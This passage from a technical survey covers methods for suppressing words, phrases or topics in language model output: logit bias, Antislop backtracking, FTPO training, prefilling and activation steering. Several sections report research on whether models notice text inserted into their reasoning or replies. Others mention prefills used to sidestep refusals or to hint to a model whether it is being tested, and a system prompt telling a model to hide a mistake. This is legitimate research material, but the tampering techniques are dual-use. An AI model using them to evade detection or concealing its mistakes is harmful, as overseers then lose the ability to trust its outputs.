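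The effect on length is less clear. Yu and colleagues report that replies with reflection were longer on average. They also cite *NoWait* (2025), in which blocking words such as "wait" and "hmm" shortened reasoning without hurting results. Because the researchers stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens, an intervention that makes the model more concise could raise accuracy just by letting it reach an answer before the limit.

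Yu and colleagues also gave the models up to 16 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The ban raised the larger model's AIME score from 48.1% to 58.8%, or about three more problems, and they concluded that correct lines of reasoning had become easier to reach. On multiple-choice sets such as MMLU-Pro, a higher score could instead come from more varied answers, which raise the chance that at least one of 16 guesses is correct.

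### Learning a bias for every token

The biases so far came from lists that people wrote. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used software to set a bias for every token in the vocabulary. They wanted to make models more accurate or concise, but their results also show how a fixed bias optimized for a goal affects the text.

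The unmodified model first answers each training problem many times, 64 times in the case of MATH, a set of competition problems. A program scores each answer. The researchers then sample positions in these answers and record which token the model wrote there and the probability it had given that token. For each token y they compute

Ẑ(y) = (1/M) Σ exp(r/τ) / π₀(y)

The sum runs over the sampled positions where y appeared, M is the total number of sampled positions, r is the score of the answer, and π₀(y) is the probability the model gave y at that position. The constant τ sets how strongly the score counts. When the goal is accuracy, exp(r/τ) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

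Dividing by the probability corrects for the fact that the model chooses some tokens more readily than others. A token with a probability of 2% gets chosen about once in fifty opportunities, so each appearance counts fifty times. The drawback is that one lucky appearance of a rare token can distort its estimate. The bias is then

δ(y) = ln(α + Ẑ(y)) − c

where α is a small constant that dampens such accidents and c makes the biases average zero. The software adds the same δ at every step of every reply.

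On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.3% to 33.1%, each with a margin of about 1.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it improved from 22.2% to 28.9%. But the GPQA test had only 45 questions, so the gain is three more correct answers and could easily be chance.

The bias for shorter answers cut Llama's average reply on MATH by 8%, from 941 to 864 tokens, and Gemma-2-9B's by 5%. Qwen3-4B's average barely changed from 1,018 tokens. The tests capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so most of Qwen's answers probably hit the cap with and without the bias, and the test could hardly have detected a change. Training a small set of added weights for the same purpose cut Llama's average to 466 tokens.

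Cohen and colleagues measured how the accuracy bias changed the log probability of each token at the places where the biased model wrote it. Of the 5,739 different tokens, 137 became more likely and 5,602 less likely. The researchers sorted the suppressed tokens into families, partly with the help of an AI system. The last column of the table gives the average change as a factor, so 0.48 means roughly half as likely.

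| Suppressed family | Tokens | Average change in log probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting words, such as "However" and "Therefore" | 44 | −0.73 | 0.48 |
| Personal names, such as "Alice" and "Kevin" | 294 | −0.30 | 0.74 |
| Mathematical topic words, such as "Equation" and "calculus" | 73 | −0.14 | 0.87 |
| Function words and ordinary prose, such as "because" | 2,536 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
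| Fragments of words | 1,525 | −0.12 | 0.89 |

The bias unintentionally discouraged words such as "because" and "calculus". These words were more common in wrong answers, which tended to ramble, start a new question or drift into the style of a web page. The bias could not discourage the rambling itself, so it discouraged thousands of words that went with it. Some word fragments also became less likely because of the words they belonged to. One was "ime", which is part of both "time" and "prime".

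More worryingly, the bias for shorter answers had the side effect of pushing down "Check" and 25 other tokens that open a verification step, since verifying makes an answer longer. As the researchers strengthened this bias, answers first became shorter without losing accuracy, then began to stop too early. The token it promoted most was "Personal", which the researchers regard as leftover text from web pages in the training data.

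The bias also promoted "Answer" with a leading space and suppressed it without one, because the form with the space tends to occur inside a short sentence, while the form without it tends to open a heading. Most hand-written lists give both forms the same bias, which loses a distinction that can be useful.

Cohen and colleagues also work out when a fixed bias could be ideal. The best correction to a token's logit usually depends on the text so far. One fixed vector can match it only if each token needs the same correction in every context, apart from a shift applied equally to all tokens, which has no effect. Stop markers and formatting come close to meeting this condition, but topics do not. For example, "waves" should become less likely in a description of a beach but stay as likely as before in a sentence about a woman greeting her friends.

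Their theorem puts a lower limit on the improvement in average score. For scores between 0 and 1, it is

V₀ (1 − e^(−1/τ)) − ε √(T/8)

where V₀ is the average variance of the unmodified model's scores on the same prompt, ε measures how far the ideal correction departs from a fixed vector, and T is the length of the reply in tokens. V₀ can't exceed 0.25 for right-or-wrong scoring. For a reply of 1,024 tokens the square root is 11.3, so the theorem promises a gain only if ε, which adds up departures over the entire vocabulary, is below about 0.02. Real tasks are unlikely to meet that condition. The formula is more useful for its direction: the penalty for ignoring context grows as replies get longer.

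### Which services accept a logit bias

Microsoft documents the same −100 to 100 range as OpenAI for the OpenAI models it hosts. Values between −1 and 1 should shift a token's likelihood, and −100 should ban it. By the formula, −100 multiplies the token's odds by about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a word that still appears after such a ban was almost certainly written with a different token.

Reasoning models are the main models that don't support logit bias, and Microsoft included it in its 2025 list of parameters unsupported by these models. In early 2026, a developer complained in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* that no official page showed which sampling parameters each GPT-5 model accepted.

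For a time, OpenAI's chat models without adjustable reasoning offered a way around this. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tested gpt-5-chat-latest reported that it accepted logit_bias but did not return log probabilities. That would allow a hand-written ban list but not the method of Cohen and colleagues, which needs the probabilities. OpenAI has been phasing these models out, with shutdown dates in July and August 2026 for the GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 versions.

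The newest models mostly reason on every request. OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" but no setting that turns reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Sol also lacks one, but OpenAI's model guide lists "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra. In an August 2026 forum post, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer reports that more reasoning models now accept temperature and top_p when reasoning is set to "none". The developer does not say whether they also accept logit_bias, so it is worth testing this on Terra with reasoning off.

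Open models do not have this problem. Cohen and colleagues list tools and services that document a logit bias, including the hosting company Fireworks AI and four programs for running models on one's own hardware: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and LM Studio. vLLM also lets users supply their own code for changing the logits at each step, which a completing-token ban requires.

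## Blocking whole phrases by backtracking

Backtracking removes an entire forbidden phrase, whereas a completing-token ban leaves most of it in the text. Paech and colleagues (ICLR 2026) built the Antislop sampler to do this. "Slop" is their word for the overused phrases that make machine-written text easy to recognize.

### Deleting a phrase and drawing again

Suppose the ban list contains "voice barely above a whisper", and the model has just written that phrase after "She answered, her". The sampler handles it in five steps:

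1. While the model generates, the software stores each token along with the probabilities of the main alternatives at that position.
2. The software searches the text for every pattern on the list.
3. When it finds one, it deletes everything from the first token of the pattern onward, which leaves "She answered, her".
4. It lowers the stored probability of "voice" at that position only, applies the min-p filter, and draws again.
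5. The model continues from the new token. If the draw produced "voice" again, the software ignores the violation at that position, because otherwise it could loop forever.

Going back to the start of the phrase gives the model better options than it has near the end. *AdapTrack* (2025) makes the same argument for code. In its example, a model starts a function name with "matrix", and a constraint then rules out the function it was about to write. Blocking one token at a time would keep "matrix" and force a different ending. Backtracking lets the model reach its second choice, "linalg.matrix_rank", which starts with a different word.

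The sampler still penalizes the first token of a banned phrase, which also makes other phrases that start with that token less likely, but only at that position. If the list contains "a testament to" and the model writes "The bridge stands as a testament to", the sampler goes back and penalizes "a". This makes "a reminder of" less likely there too, even though that phrase is not on the list. The model can still use "a" without penalty everywhere else.

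The sampler accepts several kinds of pattern. Plain strings match only whole words and ignore capitalization. For sequences of two or three words, the sampler can skip function words, so "voice barely whisper" matches several versions of the phrase. The backtracking version in the Taboo study by Candussio and colleagues compares word stems instead.

Users can also supply regular expressions, a notation for describing text patterns. These can match constructions whose wording varies, such as "It's not X, it's Y", which the sampler removed completely from the output of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They can also make a ban more selective. In the beach description, a pattern for "the waves" would block the noun but still allow the verb, as when the woman waves from the dunes.

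### Setting the strength of the ban

A setting s between 0 and 1 controls how far the sampler lowers the first token's probability:

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so before the probabilities are rescaled, this equals adding a logit bias of about −23s. The bias applies only where a banned phrase has already appeared.

Min-p then determines whether the word can return. R is the banned token's original probability divided by that of the most likely alternative. With a min-p fraction of 0.1, the filter removes the banned token if its lowered probability is less than a tenth of the most likely alternative's, and removes all the alternatives if the banned token is still more than ten times as likely as the best of them. The table gives the resulting limits.

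| s | Probability multiplied by | Equivalent logit bias | Word cannot return if R is below | Word always returns if R is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.3 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | −9.2 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.0 | 10⁻¹⁰ | −23.0 | 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |

Paech and colleagues illustrate the soft ban with a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the ban list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the sampler lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still about 5% as likely, so min-p discards it and the essay can stay about tapestry.

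The filter is essential here because without it, "Tapestry" would have about a 50% chance after rescaling, and unlikely tokens in the long tail would share the other 50%.

The outcome also depends on the settings. At s = 0.4, both words would pass the filter, and "Tapestry" would be drawn only about 17% of the time if "Mural" were the only alternative. The team's published settings for Gemma use a min-p fraction of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which would let "Mural" pass even at s = 0.2. It therefore makes sense to retest either s or the min-p fraction after changing the other.

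If none of the stored candidates is an acceptable replacement, the software leaves the banned phrase in place by default. An optional setting, forced backtracking, instead turns off the sampling filters one at a time until the software finds a replacement or runs out of candidates. This suits users who will accept an awkward sentence to keep out a banned phrase.

### Suppression and writing quality

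Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on Gemma-3-12B with ban lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. According to their published settings, the shortest list was half single words and half sequences of two or three words. In each condition, the model answered 1,000 creative writing prompts from Reddit. GPT-5 graded the answers on spelling and grammar, formatting, coherence, consistency, repetition and overall quality. The unmodified model scored 67.8 out of 100.

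Backtracking removed 100% of the banned patterns, and the writing scored slightly higher than the unmodified model's. Token banning with a logit bias of −100 lowered the score to 28 at 8,000 patterns, and the text became repetitive and incoherent, with spelling and grammar errors. The researchers consider token banning unusable even at 2,000 patterns.

The comparison with token banning is lopsided because banning the first tokens of 8,000 phrases removes a large share of ordinary vocabulary, and few people who knew this would use token bans for a list that long. The result shows that token bans don't scale, but it is weak evidence of how well they work for a list of 20 carefully chosen words.

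The 100% figure comes from matching strings against the ban list itself, so it shows only that the program works as designed. The quality scores are stronger evidence, but the rubric deals mostly with errors, so it is better for detecting broken text than for judging whether the stories became less formulaic. The researchers call for human ratings and for tests outside creative writing. They did not test whether a reader could still recognize a suppressed subject.

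The same team found a similar pattern in a second test on 96 prompts from another writing benchmark, but nobody else seems to have published a replication of the sampler's quality results. The closest independent evidence comes from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), which tested a model writing without the letter "e". Their algorithm, which randomly either adds a token or erases one, produced more coherent text than masking forbidden tokens at each step. This supports backtracking in general, but the algorithm differs too much from the Antislop sampler to count as a replication.

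Rohatgi and colleagues also describe an exact way to impose a constraint, by generating whole replies and discarding them until one satisfies it. This preserves the relative probabilities the model gives to acceptable replies, but takes far too long when violations are common. If replies contained an average of five banned phrases, scattered at random, only about one in 150 would be clean. The Antislop sampler instead repairs a single reply, which takes much less computation but doesn't guarantee that its outputs have the same distribution as the model's clean replies.

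Paech and colleagues tested whether a ban blocks legitimate uses by asking for a 500-word story that used a banned phrase exactly three times. At s = 0.4, the sampler fully permitted the phrases in these stories and still suppressed 90% of banned patterns under ordinary prompts. Complete suppression requires a hard ban, so 90% is the relevant figure for a user who wants exceptions. The test covers only explicit requests. If a banned word is the best choice but the prompt doesn't ask for it, the model gives it a lower probability than it would if asked, so the sampler may still replace it.

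### The cost in speed, and training as an alternative

Backtracking reduced throughput, the number of tokens generated per second, by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. A job that took one hour would take about three hours with the shorter list and 25 with the longer. With long lists, the sampler may backtrack hundreds of times in one reply, wasting the computation spent on each token it deletes.

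Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures. They measured them on a version that requests text from a separate server in chunks, 20 tokens long in the published settings, and checks for banned patterns only after each chunk arrives. If a banned phrase starts a chunk, the sampler has to discard the whole chunk. Building the sampler into the server would avoid some of this waste. A list of a few dozen phrases should also slow generation much less, because the model would write a listed phrase less often.

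Where speed matters, the alternative is to train the suppression into the weights. The team does this with Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). Each training example has three parts: a text that stops just before a banned phrase, the token that would have started the phrase, and several acceptable replacements for that token. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, training lowers the score of "Elara" relative to names such as "Nadia" and "Freya". The examples come from the sampler's backtracks, so someone has to run the slow method first.

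The table compares FTPO with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on the same kind of data. Diversity is relative to the unmodified model. The last column shows the scores Claude Sonnet 4 gave to stories of about 30,000 tokens.

| Gemma-3-12B | Patterns removed | Writing quality | Lexical diversity | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 47.5 |
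| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 26.9 |

By these scores, DPO lowered writing quality by 5 to 13 points, slightly less than the 6 to 15 the researchers give in their text. FTPO clearly did better, though it left more banned phrases in place than the sampler did. It was less effective on Llama-3.3-70B, where it removed only 66% of them. That model tended to deteriorate under this kind of training, so the researchers changed only its output layer.

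### New favorites replace the old ones

A fixed list cannot detect the phrases that replace the banned ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied this with character names. Across 19 models, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. They then listed each model's 20 most frequent names in the prompt and told the model not to use them.

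Matches on each model's old favorite names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but matches on other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. Gemma, for example, began naming characters Hemlock. The researchers call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. Total matches still fell by more than three-quarters, so the list did reduce repetition. It also made the names less natural. In English stories, the share of first names that appear in official US records fell from 52% to 20%.

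They also tested a Gemma model trained with FTPO and report that it avoided its banned names but used other names more often. When the prompt also banned the model's 20 most frequent names, Fitzwilliam became the most common. The training halved the repetition of common English sentence openings but did not change the repetition of the dominant Spanish one.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues put their 20-name list in the prompt and did not test the Antislop sampler. The sampler probably has the same problem, because when it blocks a word, the next most likely word becomes the most likely replacement. Paech and colleagues anticipated this, and their software can analyze text written under the first ban and add new overused phrases to the list. But the published settings for 2,000 patterns set the quotas for these additions to zero.

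For names, a running count of those already used works better than a fixed list. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models write stories with placeholders and then propose five sets of names for each story. Software chose a set that avoided names the model had already used often. Matches fell to 0.4%, but the method used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens. It needs no access to probabilities, so it also works with closed models. Replacing an overused phrase is harder because the sentence around it may have to change. The researchers predict, but have not tested, that banning "shimmer" would produce more "glimmer".

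### Software support

KoboldCpp, a program for running models on a personal computer, added phrase banning in version 1.76, with a limit of 48 phrases. It delays showing text as the model writes because it may have to delete the last few words. The delay increases with the length of the longest banned phrase.

The generator in ExLlamaV2, another program for running open models, accepts a list of banned strings. Paech and colleagues describe this as similar backtracking with a hard ban, so a user who wants the model to be able to write "tapestry" when asked would need Paech and colleagues' sampler instead.

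Users should check whether their software would treat such a list as whole phrases or as individual tokens. Sukino, who publishes a list of overused phrases for KoboldCpp and programs based on ExLlama, warns that other programs and online services can ban only individual tokens, so pasting the list into them would ban pieces of common words and ruin the output.

Paech and colleagues released one version of their sampler for the Transformers library and another that works with any server offering OpenAI's older text-completion interface, including vLLM. The server has to return the probabilities of the top candidate tokens and continue from a partly written reply. Many closed models no longer support one or both, so backtracking is mostly practical with open models.

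## Starting the model's reply for it

Prefilling is a simpler method than the Antislop sampler, in which the user writes the opening of the reply and the model continues it. Both methods need a server that can continue a partly written reply.

### How a prefill works

A chat model receives the conversation as one sequence of tokens, with special markers that show where each turn begins. The software normally ends this sequence with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes from there. To prefill the reply, the user adds text after that marker, and the model continues the text as its own reply.

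Chat software usually adds an end-of-turn marker after each message. The prefill must not end with one, or the model is likely to start afresh instead of continuing the sentence.

Anthropic's *Create a Message* has an example where the user asks for the Greek name for the sun and offers three lettered answers. The prefill is "The best answer is (", so the next token is almost certain to be a letter. The service returns only the continuation, so the user's program has to join it to the prefill. An older Anthropic guide warns that a prefill ending in a space causes an error. This is probably because the space is normally part of the next word's token.

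Prefilling doesn't edit logits or activations, and the model can still mention the suppressed concept later in the reply. Suppose an opening about dunes lowers the chance that each sentence mentions the sea from 30% to 10%, independently of the other sentences. The share of ten-sentence replies that mention the sea then falls only from 97% to 65%.

### What to write in the opening

The user can state the restriction or simply start on another subject. For the beach description, the two kinds of prefill might be:

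- "I will describe this beach without mentioning the sea."
- "Marram grass holds the dunes in place, and"

The first prefill puts "sea" in the visible reply, so the reply fails a string match before the model has written anything. The word also stays in the model's input at every later step. The second prefill avoids both problems, but the user's request for a beach remains in the input. After a few sentences about grass and sand, the model could easily write "From the top of the dunes, a path leads down to the water."

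In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models prompts containing "do not mention X", added as many as 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the probability of X. The forbidden word was more likely than in their baseline, especially when the added text was related to the topic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed little or no increase.

The study's baseline was the same kind of prompt with the most text after the prohibition, so a word could count as more likely just because it had appeared recently. Some of the models, including GPT-2 Small, were never trained to follow instructions. The study is therefore weak evidence that prohibiting a word makes it more likely, and it tested prompts rather than prefills. Still, leaving the forbidden word out of a prefill has no downside.

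### Prefilling the reasoning

With a reasoning model, the user can prefill the reasoning instead of the visible answer. Stating the restriction there does less harm, because many applications don't show the reasoning to the reader.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested this on IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with rules that software can check. When a prompt asked for an itinerary without commas, the researchers started the model's reasoning with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." The share of replies that followed every rule rose by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points across four open models. Inserting such sentences at the start of the reasoning worked better than inserting them later.

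The model with the largest gain improved by 6.7 points over the plain prompt, but by only 1.9 points, or about ten prompts out of 500, over a prompt that repeated the rule. Most of the benefit therefore came from repeating the rule, and little from where it was repeated. The rules also concerned things like punctuation and format, which are easier to check while writing than a topic is.

A model can also abandon reasoning that someone else began. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the opening of a model's reasoning, and every model tested could correct at least some of them. An evaluator could likewise open the reasoning with a remark about whether the prompt is a test. This matters mainly for refusals and comes up again in the discussion of them.

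### How long the opening matters

A longer prefill keeps the concept out of more of the reply, but only because the user has written more of the reply. No published work seems to measure how long a prefill keeps the model off a topic. The closest evidence is about the length of reasoning.

*Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies three small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. These models tend to reason at length when they start with "Okay" or "Alright" and briefly when they start with "To" or "First". The researchers took existing reasoning, changed its first token, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue from there.

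On grade-school math problems, changing a long opener to "To" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%. Changing a short opener to "Okay" lengthened the remaining reasoning from 48 tokens to 510. The second change had much less effect on the 7-billion-parameter model, whose remaining reasoning grew from 43 tokens to 75.

The first token can have this effect because every later step can draw on it directly through attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues found that the first token mattered mostly at a small fraction of later positions. Blocking attention to it at the most sensitive positions reduced the difference in length between outputs starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" by 51% to 96%, depending on the model and problem set. A prefill can therefore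 affect text hundreds of tokens later. It is unknown whether an opening about dunes would keep its influence in the same way, because a topic also depends on what the user asked for.

### The topic before the first token

A prefill on a different subject may also conflict with what the model was about to write. G. and Lindsey (2026) studied this in *From Simulation to Enaction* with eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," and the other named a topic, such as haggis. The other seven pairs covered a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention.

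The researchers first sampled 50 replies to each open prompt at temperature 1. They compared an instruct model, which has had further training to act as an assistant, with the base model it came from. In all eight domains, the instruct model repeated its most common topic more often and named fewer different topics. They concluded that the instruct model settles on a topic before generating its first token.

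The samples show only that the topic is predictable. A model that chose its topic while writing the first sentence could produce the same 50 replies if it nearly always made the same choice. Either way, suppressing the topic with an opening about something else means overcoming the model's strong tendency to write about it. Such an opening also raised output entropy, which a later section covers.

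### Can a model tell that someone else wrote the opening?

G. and Lindsey then tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could report a prefill. The system prompt told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its reply. The model had to answer the question, examine its answer and end with a verdict. The prefills came from the model's own answers to the specific prompts, so "Haggis is" might open the reply to "Think of a food".

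In five domains (food, sport, element, art form and technology), the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. The researchers chose these five because the model reliably detected short prefills of 4 to 15 tokens there, so the range overstates how well it detects prefills in general.

As a model reads, it saves vectors for each token, called keys and values, which attention uses at later steps. The researchers next replaced the vectors for "Think of a food" in the user's message with those for "Describe haggis" and left the reply unchanged. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 for the chemical element.

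In the reverse test, the model answered an open prompt freely, and the researchers then swapped in the vectors for a specific prompt on another topic. In all eight domains, at least one timing of the swap made the model wrongly report a prefill. The swap could cause this error even after the model had finished its answer and was about to examine it, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to say whether its answer was prefilled.

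G. and Lindsey interpret the stored vectors as a record of what the model intended to write. A simpler explanation is that the vectors contain the question. After the swap, the model is in effect judging whether "Haggis is" fits a request to describe haggis, and it does. The experiment shows that the verdict depends on how well the reply matches the stored user turn, but not whether the vectors hold the model's plan or the user's words.

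### Noticing a prefill and drifting away from it

For suppressing a concept, whether the model follows the opening matters more than whether it can identify who wrote it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text favoring the other answer and recorded whether the model returned to its original one. Afterwards they asked the model whether anyone had tampered with its earlier text.

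The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5. Some totals follow from the shares the researchers give for each combination of noticing and returning.

| Where the inserted text stood | Model said the text was not its own | Model returned to its own preference |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the reasoning | 35% | 49% |
| Opening of the visible answer, about 25 words | 28% to 35% | 12% to 19% |
| A complete earlier reply | 9% | about 33% |

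The model never raised a false alarm about text it had written itself. The "reasoning" was a section of the visible reply marked as thinking, because the service did not let the researchers write in the model's real reasoning. The first row may therefore not apply to hidden reasoning.

Claude models noticed the inserted text much more often when another model had reworded it, but they were about as likely to follow it. Whether they followed it depended mainly on whether it matched their usual answer. Writing a prefill in the model's own style may therefore make it less noticeable, but probably won't stop the model from returning to what it would usually say. These results concern preferences between two named options, though, and a model may return to a topic more or less readily than to a preference.

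Four of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, almost never reported a prefill. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues asked models to continue conversations in which some replies had been replaced, without telling them about the tampering. The models almost never remarked on it, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A prefill can still fail visibly, as in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), where off-topic text placed in a reply was enough to make a model restart its answer.

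### Where prefilling is available

Anthropic's models have rejected prefills since Claude 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Earlier models still accept them, but few remain. Anthropic lists end-of-life dates of November 30, 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and January 22, 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5, and none for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models accept a prefill only when a program retries a refused request on another model and resends the partial text of the refused reply.

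Developers have even less control over the model's reasoning. Anthropic's older guide did not allow prefills in extended thinking, the company's name for visible step-by-step reasoning. According to an Anthropic support page, the service also checks on several recent models that a block of reasoning is sent back with the same conversation that produced it, and returns an error if the conversation has changed.

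The substitutes that Anthropic recommends depend on what the prefill was for:

| Purpose of the prefill | Recommended substitute |
|---|---|
| Force a format such as JSON | Structured outputs, which hold the reply to a set schema |
| Choose from fixed labels | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only those labels |
| Skip an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt |
| Avoid a needless refusal | A clearer request |
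| Continue an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes where the reply stopped |

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that a request can no longer force that model to use a tool, so structured outputs are a safer choice than the tool option.

None of these substitutes keeps a topic out of ordinary prose. Anthropic's general advice to tell the model what to do instead of what to avoid is more useful. A request to describe only the sand, the dunes and the plants steers the model away from the sea without naming it. Anthropic still accepts assistant messages earlier in the conversation, so a user could also add an invented exchange in which the assistant described another beach without mentioning the sea. The last row of the table for Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that such an example would often work, but not reliably.

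Prefilling always works on an open-weight model that the user runs, but only some hosted models support it. Wang and colleagues tested 75 combinations of model and provider from 14 companies through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and prefilling worked in only 23. The models that worked included Qwen3-coder, DeepSeek V3 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

The other combinations did not reliably continue the text. Some services may accept a prefill without an error and then start a new reply, so the absence of an error does not show that prefilling works. Readers can easily repeat the researchers' test by sending an unfinished sentence such as "I prefer coffee because I" as the start of the reply and checking several times that the model completes it instead of greeting the user or repeating the words.

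## Steering hidden activations away from a concept

Steering can act on every token, because a hook changes the activations each time its layer produces an output. A prefill changes only the start of the reply, so the model can return to the topic a few sentences later. To steer, the user needs a direction that represents the concept, a layer in which to remove that direction, and a rule for how much of it to remove.

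### Finding the direction

The simplest method compares the model's activations on two groups of texts:

1. Collect texts that contain the concept and similar texts that do not, such as beach descriptions with and without the sea.
2. Run the model on all of them and save the activations from one layer.
3. Average the activations of each group and subtract the second average from the first. This gives a vector w.
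4. Divide w by its length, which gives v, a direction of length 1.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), used 72 texts with each concept and 72 without it. The two groups should differ only in the concept, because the averages reflect every consistent difference between them. But OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the model under test wrote the texts without it, in reply to different prompts. The resulting directions probably contain some of the difference between the two models' writing styles.

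In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having the same model answer each of 50 prompts under two contrasting system prompts, such as one asking for honesty and one for deflection. They then trained a classifier to separate the activations from the two sets of answers and used its weights as the direction.

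On Llama-3.3-70B, this direction was almost the same as the difference of averages, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.94 for honesty and 0.99 for compassion (1 means the same direction). On Qwen3.6-27B, the similarity for honesty was 0.80 because the two groups overlapped more. The classifier also gives a threshold between the groups, which some steering rules require.

A third option is to train the vector w, adjusting it until adding it to the activations makes the model likely to write the texts that contain the concept. This takes more computation than averaging.

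The last option requires no texts because it takes v from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained tool that splits activations into many features, each with its own direction. Researchers have published SAEs for several open models, with a label for each feature, so a user can search the labels for "sea" and use the matching feature's direction as v. But software wrote the labels, and they often describe particular tokens instead of a broader idea. Candussio and colleagues also tried SAE features in their Taboo study.

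### Removing it

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) for texts that mention the sea and (1, 1) for texts that don't. The difference, w, is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing w by 5 gives v, which is (0.6, 0.8).

The dot product h·v measures how far an activation vector h extends in the sea direction v. Here it equals 0.6 times the first number in h plus 0.8 times the second. Texts with the sea in them average 6.4, and texts without it average 1.4.

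One way to remove the concept is to subtract a fixed amount a of the direction from every token:

h′ = h − a v

The other is to project the direction out, which subtracts exactly as much of v as the token contains:

h′ = h − (h·v) v

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and a token has activations h = (5, 5), then h·v is 7. Subtracting av with a = 5 gives (5 − 3, 5 − 4), or (2, 1), and the dot product falls to 2. Projecting out v subtracts 7v, or (4.2, 5.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6) and a dot product of zero.

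The table also includes two tokens that have little to do with the sea. The last column shows a one-sided projection, which replaces h·v in the formula with zero when h·v is negative.

| Activations | h·v before | After subtracting 5v | After projecting out | After one-sided projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | (2, 1); h·v = 2 | (0.8, −0.6); h·v = 0 | (0.8, −0.6); h·v = 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | (−1, −4); h·v = −3.8 | (1.28, −0.96); h·v = 0 | (1.28, −0.96); h·v = 0 |
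| (1, −2) | −1 | (−2, −6); h·v = −6 | (1.6, −1.2); h·v = 0 | (1, −2); h·v = −1 |

Subtraction removes the same amount from every token, whether or not the token is related to the concept. The second token started close to the average for clean text and ended far below it, in a range that may never have occurred during training. Subtraction also leaves part of the sea concept in the first token unless a is larger.

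Projecting out needs no strength setting, but it assumes that a score of zero means "no sea", whereas the average clean text in this example scores 1.4. It also raises the third token from −1 to 0, which moves it slightly toward the sea concept. The one-sided version does not change that token.

The user also has to choose which tokens to steer. Steering only the reply leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, and the model can still attend to them. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama toward honesty under a system prompt instructing it to hide a mistake. With the same vector and strength, its honesty score was 75 out of 100 when they steered all tokens and 38 when they steered only the reply. Someone who wants to suppress a topic that the prompt raises should probably steer the prompt's tokens too.

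### Choosing the layer and the strength

The best layer to steer depends on the model. Herbster and colleagues tried every layer of both models and got the best results at layers 26 and 29 of Llama's 80 and at layer 32 of Qwen's 64. Steering worked poorly at the earliest and latest layers. A search can therefore focus on the middle layers, but it has to be repeated for each model.

Strengths are easier to compare if a is expressed as a multiple of the gap between the two averages (5 in the example). When Herbster and colleagues steered all tokens, they chose fixed strengths between two and five times the gap, depending on the model and trait. Steering this strongly moves most tokens well past the target group's average.

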